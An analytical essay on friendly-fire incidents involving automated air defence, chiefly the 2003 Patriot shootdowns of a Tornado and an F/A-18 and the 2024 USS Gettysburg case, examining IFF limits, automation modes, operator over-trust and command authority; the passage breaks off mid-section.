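# Autonomous military systems and the use of force against friendly personnel

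## Kinds of harm to one's own side, and how an air defence system decides to fire

Armed forces sometimes kill their own people. Some of these deaths are mistakes. Others are deaths that commanders foresaw and accepted in order to stop something worse, and a few result from a decision to shoot at someone the shooter knew was on the same side. Computers have been involved in such decisions for decades, above all in air defence, where some systems can select a target and launch a missile at it without a person's approval. This raises the questions of who may decide to harm the people a force exists to serve, and whether a machine could ever make that decision.

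"Friendly personnel" are members of one's own or allied forces and anyone else the force is there to protect, such as civilians. The three kinds of harm to them are fratricide, accepted harm and deliberate force. The question of authority arises at a different point in each.

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is fire that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that in March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its crew of two, after mistaking it for an Iraqi missile. In such cases, a battery crew with authority to shoot at enemies uses it on the wrong object. A rule against firing on friendly aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, because nobody at the battery thought it was friendly. The important questions here are who has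 the authority to identify an object as hostile and how much evidence they need.

Accepted harm is harm to one's own side that is foreseen and tolerated for the sake of another aim. A commander facing many aircraft and cruise missiles at once may accept weaker evidence of identity, and a greater risk of hitting friendly aircraft, to keep even one of them from reaching its target. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), allows this and reserves the choice to the commander. A machine that fires under these conditions applies a human decision, perhaps made days earlier, about how far to risk some lives to protect others, and letting the machine make that decision itself would give it much more authority.

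Deliberate force is force aimed at a member of one's own side whom the shooter knows to be one. A guard who shoots a fellow soldier to stop him killing others in their barracks uses deliberate force. Better identification would not help the guard, who already knows who the man is. The guard's open questions are what the man intends, what else might stop him, and who has the right to order the shot. The obvious justification is self-defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give unit commanders a right and a duty to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and extend this to the defence of other US forces nearby. They have enemy aircraft in mind, but the test is based on conduct, so a comrade can meet it too. Israel's Hannibal Directive, on the capture of soldiers by the enemy, is a borderline case between deliberate force and accepted harm.

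The same death can also be classified differently depending on whose decision one considers. A death caused by an operator's mistake may also result from a risk that planners knowingly accepted when they chose how sensitive the equipment should be.

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act, or command". It allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility. If that principle also applies to machines, a person is responsible for whatever a machine does with its authority, even if that person could see or stop little of it at the time.

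### One engagement, step by step

Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, consists of a radar, a set of missile launchers and a staffed control station. It can shoot at aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), describes the two crew members most relevant here. A tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

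Suppose a battery is guarding an air base and an object appears at the edge of its radar's coverage. So far the crew have only a detection, an object of possible military interest that nobody has recognised. The radar keeps measuring the object's position, and the computer joins the successive positions into a track, its record of that one object.

The computer next classifies the track by comparing its flight profile and other features with stored criteria. It labels the track as a type of object, such as an aircraft or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions. Determining whether the object is friendly or hostile is a separate step that the Army calls identification. For this, the battery sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with its own code. The two steps overlap in Patriot because its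 criteria for a hostile missile include the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence. A missing reply can therefore help lead the computer to classify an object as a missile.

The crew and the computer also work out where the object is heading, when it will arrive, and which launcher should deal with it. Then they have to check the case against the rules of engagement, the orders that lay down when, against whom and on whose authority a force may fire. For air defence, the U.S. Army includes several things under that name. Hostile criteria list what counts as grounds for declaring an object hostile: beginning an attack, for example, or taking up an attacking posture. A ballistic missile has such a distinctive path that its trajectory will generally do. There is also a weapons control status, which sets how free a unit is to fire:

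- Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

An unidentified aircraft therefore may not be fired on under "tight" but may be under "free", even if its behaviour is the same. Units keep the right of self-defence under every weapons control status.

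The rules also set who may authorize fire. Engagement authority starts with the commander of the whole joint force, who can delegate it. For Patriot shots at aircraft, a higher headquarters typically sends the order to the battery over voice and data links. Small short-range units more often decide for themselves, based on what they see.

Patriot's radar supports its missile in flight, and an operator can still abort it after launch. The order "hold fire" means that missiles already in the air must, if technically possible, be kept from hitting. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence but lets a missile in flight carry on to its target. Someone who has just realised that the target is a friendly aircraft needs to order "hold fire", and has seconds to remember which order to give.

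### What an unanswered query proves

Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones was already a problem before radar. As early as 1928 the British were speculating about sirens, whistles and "singing" wires that would identify a friendly aircraft through cloud, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology. Radar made the problem more serious because it detected aircraft too far away for anyone to see their markings. By the Second World War the usual solution was the transponder, a radio set that replies automatically when it receives the right signal. Later versions added encryption, including Mode 4, which US forces used from the 1960s, and its successor, Mode 5, which they were ordered to adopt by June 2020. Asia Times reports that Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds, while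 Mode 4 changed it once a day.

A correct coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not have the code. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because friendly aircraft sometimes don't reply either. The transponder may have failed without the crew knowing, as the Tornado's had. Breaking Defense (2020) notes that pilots sometimes switch it off so that its replies will not reveal them. Many small drones carry no IFF, and an ally may never have bought the equipment.

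Suppose 1,000 aircraft are in the air, 980 of them friendly, and one friendly transponder in twenty fails to answer. That gives 49 silent friendly aircraft. If all 20 enemy aircraft are silent as well, 71 per cent of the 69 silent aircraft are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and failure to answer would probably not justify firing. Yet the Army's examples of hostile criteria include failure to give a friendly code. Both positions can be reasonable, depending on how many friendly aircraft are flying and how often their transponders fail. But a criterion written for airspace with mostly enemy aircraft becomes dangerous when a force uses it where most aircraft are friendly.

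An industry source told Breaking Defense that a crew needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before firing. The "positive hostile" has to come from a source other than IFF. Controllers may have watched the aircraft take off from an enemy airfield. Radar echoes from a jet engine's spinning blades can identify the engine, but different aircraft can share an engine, and allies and enemies may fly the same aircraft. If these methods fail, the fallback is procedural identification, which counts aircraft as friendly if they keep to agreed routes, heights and times. Those that stray may count as hostile if nothing else identifies them.

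Mode 5 has a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. It cannot get a reply from a transponder that has lost power. Planners knew before 2003 that IFF could fail. In December 2002, the Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* gave US commanders options for operating when Mode 4 was not working normally, including changes to the rules of engagement.

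### Where a person acts

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) diagrams the Patriot decision cycle in four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The radar detects and classifies the object. People add outside information and context, and apply the rules of engagement. After launch, a person can still abort the missile.

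Patriot's two operating modes differ at the "decide" stage. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a mistaken belief about which mode the console is in, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

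In Hawley's own account, this difference is much larger than it looks on the diagram, where only one box out of four differs. He writes that automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement while it runs. One is the order "engage hold", which stops the system from automatically engaging a particular track, though the Army mainly uses it to avoid firing twice at the same target.

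A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to begin, its computer controlled the battle. That design was reasonable for nuclear war, where tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace, where classification and identification errors are more likely, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all.

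A machine's error can also lead to a mistaken shot in semi-automatic mode, because the operator who authorises the shot often relies on a label supplied by the computer. In practice, that label may determine the target. Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis ships can also identify tracks automatically, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this function can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and the mistaken protection of enemies.

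### Why missile defence leaves so little time

Speed is the standard reason for automation. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Bertuccelli gives rough timings for the steps of a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. Together these steps take 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi Al Samoud missile's whole flight lasts three to four minutes, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

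On these figures, a person might have time to approve a shot at one missile, but not at each of several arriving together. Hawley has doubts about automatic mode, but accepts a high level of automation against such saturation attacks. He also thinks the details of any ballistic missile engagement are too complex, and the time too short, for a person to control them directly.

A second argument for automation rests on the number of lives at stake. Bertuccelli observes that a missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft kills fewer than ten. Suppose the round figures are 1,000 and 10 deaths, firing always stops a real threat, and *p* is the probability that the track is one. Firing then saves more lives than it takes, on average, whenever 1,000 × *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 1 per cent. Under that rule, a battery would be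 right to fire at tracks that were almost certainly friendly.

But this result depends on the assumption that the threat would kill 1,000 people. If it would kill ten, *p* has to exceed one half. The silent aircraft in the earlier example, each with a 29 per cent chance of being hostile, would be targets under the first assumption but not the second. Somebody has to choose between the two, and a machine in automatic mode will act on the choice whether or not anyone made it consciously. The setting is another form of accepted harm, and the need to fire quickly is no reason to hurry the decision about it.

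### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In writing about automation, an autonomous system is one that acts without a person. Hawley defines it strictly, as a system whose own algorithms control everything, with no human guidance and no way for a human to intervene. US weapons policy has its own definition. The U.S. Army, however, uses "autonomous operations" for a firing unit that has lost all communication with its higher headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire, under the rules and orders already received, so autonomy in this sense gives a person more responsibility.

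Accounts of the Tornado's loss make it easy to confuse a battery being cut off from its headquarters with a computer firing automatically. The Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew as "operating autonomously" because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment had restricted the installation to "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for a computer setting. Neither phrase shows whether the console was in automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless somebody stops it, or semi-automatic mode, in which the crew authorise every shot by hand. A battery can use either mode whether or not it is in contact with its headquarters.

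## The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The battery that destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March had almost no contact with its headquarters. The batteries involved in the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 eleven days later were in contact with their headquarters and acting on its orders, but their consoles were in automatic mode.

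Neither crew meant to shoot at an aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and noted that the batteries had no air defence role. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Who had authority to fire depended on how the computer labelled the track. A crew would normally have needed an order from a higher headquarters to fire at an unknown aircraft, but if the computer labelled the same track a missile, quicker rules applied and the Patriot units could decide for themselves.

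### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before three in the morning local time. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names its crew as Kevin Main and David Williams. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's IFF before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the RAF Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published, found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The Board thought its power supply had probably failed, a fault that the cockpit instruments did not always show.

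A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many missile models in service around the world, and a jet coming down to land could meet them. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

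The battery was under a "weapons tight" restriction, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The restriction did not protect the Tornado, because the aircraft was mistaken for an incoming anti-radiation missile, which counts as hostile.

The crew might also have identified the aircraft by Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The Board suspected that the missing communications suite had made the codes harder to get. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at MIT, points out that this left the battery with only the encrypted Mode 4 for identification, and Mode 4 failed. Mode 1 might not have saved the aircraft either. If the whole transponder had lost power, it presumably would not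 have replied in any mode. The Board found only that the missing codes made the accident more probable.

A wider view of the airspace might have helped more. According to The Cove, the first Tornado of the pair had a working IFF. A Patriot crew who could see both aircraft returning together along an agreed route, one of them identified as friendly, would have had good reason to doubt the symbol displayed for the second.

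Estimates of how long the crew had to decide vary. The Board's figure is about one minute. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which would include the missile's flight, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives under ten seconds. The Board's figure is better than Hawley's because the Board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions the time only in passing. The difference matters because the Board also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Ten seconds would have left little time for that, but a minute might have been enough.

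Waiting, however, went against the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the symbol was correct and they waited, they could lose the radar and perhaps their lives. To judge whether to wait, they needed to know how often the symbol was wrong, but their training had not covered false alarms.

The Board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot system: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the aircraft's IFF, the routes and airspace controls, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, gave more weight to the aircraft's IFF transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*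 (2004) reports that its investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. Nobody was disciplined.

Both inquiries accepted that the crew had followed the rules, which implies that the rules were at fault. British ministers told Parliament in a written statement (Hansard, 2004) that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Some risk to friendly aircraft may be worth accepting if it improves protection against real missiles. Here it improved protection very little, judging by the Board's view that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The published summary does not identify who chose the broader criteria.

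### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an attack by this kind of missile.

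Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic so that they could take cover, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing" and may have thought the radar was Iraqi. The Defense Science Board also describes the attack as one on a supposed enemy missile site. If that is right, a person with full manual control of the weapon made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews because he, like them, seemed to be about to be killed and had no time to identify the threat.

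Other pilots were worried too. A history by Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes allied aircrew who found a Patriot radar locked on to them, released chaff to confuse it, manoeuvred hard and called the airborne control aircraft to get the battery to break off. *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), a memorial page that reprints news reports, reports that White, a 30-year-old Navy lieutenant, told his family in an email that the planned air routes had to steer pilots away from the Army's Patriots.

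### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. That step was supposed to be the human check. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have been a more direct way to add one, but it would have slowed the response to ballistic missiles. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7, according to an Army command's report described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

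On 2 April White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, with a second F/A-18, over the area around Karbala. Patriots were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division there. On Hawley's account the shootdown then went as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare. He ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
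3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer already had a target it could engage, and only the launchers' standby status was holding it back.
4. The first launcher to become available fired.
5. The interceptor, a PAC-3, destroys its target by colliding with it. As it neared the predicted meeting point it switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile there but did find the F/A-18.

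White radioed that he had seen two launches, and tried to evade. The missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds later, according to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders' safeguard, which added a human decision to the process, made this an easy mistake. In semi-automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready does only that, since someone must still authorise the shot. In automatic mode, with a hostile track on the screen, the same order is effectively an order to fire, and the director did not realise this when he gave it.

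Central Command's published summary gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which mistakenly gave it a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same error and concluded that it was itself among the targets. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". According to the Post, the command post then ordered two missiles launched. But NBC News quotes the summary as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles were launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching that status. This wording fits Hawley's version, in which the order was only to prepare.

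The two accounts disagree about whether the radars were tracking a real aircraft or nothing at all. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, and only his later article describes a false track. A false track would explain how a fighter came to look like a much faster ballistic missile, which Central Command did not explain. The Army command's report also said that interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield might have contributed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry were classified.

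The distinction matters in practice because better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles could prevent the mislabelling of a real jet, but neither they nor an IFF query can help when the track corresponds to no object. Probably no one queried White's aircraft. According to one of the reprinted news reports, Patriot did not look for an IFF reply from a target it had identified as a missile, because missiles carry no transponders. The Tornado's battery did send a query, so this may have applied only to ballistic missiles. Where it did apply, mislabelling an aircraft as a missile prevented the check most likely to reveal the error.

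The agreement between the two batteries was also less reassuring than it seemed. Suppose that each radar has a one in 100 chance of showing a false missile. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one only once in 10,000 cases. But if the same interference or a flaw in shared software causes both errors, the second report adds almost nothing to the first. The staff had little chance to learn how common such errors were. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) reports that Patriot units around the region did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw.

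### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (individual aircraft flights) and about 60 Patriot fire units. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

With two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties, the chance that a given friendly flight would be shot at by a Patriot was about one in 20,000. Hawley reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. This second figure, the chance that a Patriot engagement was aimed at a friendly aircraft, is closer to what a crew needs to know before firing.

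The share of engagements that are wrong is hard to reduce when real targets are rare. If *E* is the number of wrong engagements and *T* the number of right ones, that share is *E* / (*E* + *T*). With *T* at nine, keeping the share below 1 per cent requires *E* to be less than about 0.09. Over 41,000 sorties, that is one error in roughly 450,000 sorties, about 22 times better than Patriot's record in 2003. With some 60 fire units watching all those flights, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to occur.

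If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, again with two errors, only 0.2 per cent of engagements would have been wrong, though neither the equipment nor the crews would have been any better. The Defense Science Board's main criticism was that the Army ran Patriot in a way suited to heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and operators who had learned to trust the software. In Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged.

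Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent limits for a count of two are about 0.24 and 7.2, which would put the underlying share of wrong engagements anywhere from 3 to 45 per cent. Many of the 41,000 flights presumably never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,000. Neither figure includes the F-16, because its pilot fired first.

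Despite the 18 per cent figure, coalition forces may have been safer with Patriot than without it. None of the nine missiles it engaged caused any damage or deaths, and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says the system undoubtedly saved many lives. One missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed more people than the three who died in the shootdowns. But the coalition could have stopped the nine missiles without losing the two aircraft. The criteria that led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado were for anti-radiation missiles and played no part in intercepting ballistic ones, and a plain order to hold fire until told otherwise would have avoided the risk created by the standby arrangement.

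### Why the crews trusted the computer

The errors were foreseeable. CBS News reported that a 1996 Pentagon document had described "very high 'fratricide' levels" for Patriot in tests in the early 1990s, and that the military had confirmed friendly fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. The weakness of Mode 4 was just as well known, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. In 1992, Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automating air defence. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

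Hawley's early studies had supported the Army's first guidance against using automatic mode. He called the software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. By his account, the Army changed its mind because of the 1991 Gulf War. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, the results seemed good, and stories of near misses with friendly aircraft did little to reduce the enthusiasm. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Tests continued to show that the software misclassified tracks, but the operators' training and procedures did not reflect this.

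In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the two shootdowns. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to two causes. The first was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without finding out whether people could do it. The second was "automation misuse", the crews' habit of relying on the system more than its record justified. Hawley put little blame on the crews for this, since they were doing as the Army had taught them.

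The operators were also left to monitor the system, a job that people do badly. Someone who watches a mostly reliable display for weeks becomes less alert and gets little practice at taking control. Brittle software requires intervention in unusual situations, which is when operators are least likely to understand what is happening. In automatic mode, Patriot also gave them few opportunities to intervene.

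In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. The Tornado's destruction fits this description well. The Patriot crew decided to launch, but they had little to go on apart from the computer's label and an unanswered query, and they had been trained to act on the label. Removing them might have changed nothing. The Army's information paper found that Patriot units had only minimal knowledge of the system's initial settings and of how these affected the air battle, so operators could hardly judge when to overrule its labels.

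Hawley has an interest in defending his own prediction, but others independently reached similar conclusions. The RAF Board criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry as condemning a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", and says it considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army's lessons-learned centre added, in a briefing obtained by Government Executive, that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

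Nobody has compared well-trained and poorly trained crews in the same situation with the same software. A test of revised software in 2006 came closest. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. This suggests that new software was not enough by itself, but because the test crews had been badly prepared, the result cannot show how much of the fault lay with the training and how much with the machine.

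### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not terminating the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he has never believed that they knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

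Hawley has the better case on the board's stated ground. If White's father was right about the timing, the director had less than ten seconds to realise that his order had caused a launch, that the missile he was defending against did not exist, and that a friendly aircraft was in the way. The earlier order is harder to excuse. An officer who controls several batteries ought to know what mode they are in, and Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedure for bringing the launchers to ready. A reprimand for that order would have been easier to defend, though it would still have punished the director rather than the people who created the conditions for his mistake.

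The recommendation seems to have had no effect. When Central Command published its summary in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, a spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want any, saying, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

### What changed

Patriot units work under the Air Force's operational control. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force withdrew all their authority to engage, even in self-defence, a right that US doctrine otherwise leaves with every unit. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

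The Air Force had reason to impose the new rule, having just seen the Army's safeguard fail. But the rule moved the risk from aircrew to the soldiers the batteries were protecting, who might now be hit by a missile while a crew waited for permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so nobody found out how large that risk was. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

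The Army also replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called "Weapon Safe", which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Preparing to fire and agreeing to fire are now separate acts, which removes the ambiguity that misled the tactical director. The Army added satellite radios at battalion level and software to classify aircraft and missiles better. It also tested a larger command post for engagements, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft's IFF answer a live query after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

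Training changed less. Patriot trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question how the computer classifies a target, but in 2017 Hawley found that courses were not substantially longer and that the Army still reassigned people before they became experts. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's test director had already warned that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, a remark Hawley quotes in Armed Forces Journal.

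Later equipment has dealt with some of the technical faults. DOT&E described an upgrade meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks. Its testing ended in August 2017, more than 14 years after a false track may have led to White's death. In August 2019 the Army linked a Patriot radar to two smaller Sentinel radars. DOT&E reported that operators used the Sentinels to follow a mock cruise missile beyond the Patriot radar's coverage. Such a network should make a battery less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado. However, it will not help a crew who have learned to accept whatever label appears on the screen, and it may make a shared error look like independent confirmation.

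New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a 2026 commentary, says that after past failures militaries moved swiftly to identify the problem and apply the lessons. This overstates the Army's record on training. The Cove's article treats the lessons as not yet learned elsewhere. Australia was about to introduce NASAMS, another highly automated air defence system, and the article warns that its officers will have to know why the system recommends a shot and when to refuse. It proposes keeping them in the job for longer than normal Army careers allow.

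The Army command that ran Patriot in 2003 had recommended considering more senior officers to lead the batteries, because decisions had to be made so quickly. In 2025 Patriot crews defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against a massed Iranian missile attack. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation for attacks of this sort. General Caine afterwards asked his audience to imagine themselves as the tactical director, whom he described as a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26 (quoted in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*). The "ready" order in 2003 had come from an officer in the same post.

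## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the Kuwait shootdowns of 2026

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army added a setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement. The Army added this setting on the assumption that a person who has to decide to fire will notice when the target is friendly. Two later cases test that assumption. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two American jets. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three more American jets, and early reports blamed a single fighter pilot.

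### Two launches in the Red Sea

USS *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser ran air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. On 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. According to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. There were also reports of more drones in the air, and after these attacks the crew had good reason to expect another missile.

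Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation report, puts both of the cruiser's mistaken launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The first target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets and was coming back to land. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

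A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile curving towards them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one to two plane lengths behind the aircraft, close enough to shake it. The missile probably just missed, since the crew saw it go past and explode in the water, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact", which might suggest that somebody aborted it.

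People elsewhere in the strike group were already seeing signs that the target was friendly. At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, on what had been labelled an enemy cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

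Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). He had about a minute, more than the Patriot director had in 2003, and a lawyer on his staff had seen evidence that the cruiser had misidentified its target. But in that minute his staff had to believe the lawyer over the cruiser's identification, reach the cruiser and make themselves heard. Once the second missile was in the air, they also had to give the right order, because "cease fire" would not have stopped it.

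The cruiser targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. If someone on watch stopped that engagement, the human check worked for one of the three aircraft.

### What the watch believed

A ship's crew can recognise a returning jet by its reply to an IFF query, by the position it reports over a data network, or by knowing when and where to expect it. On *Gettysburg*, all three methods failed at once.

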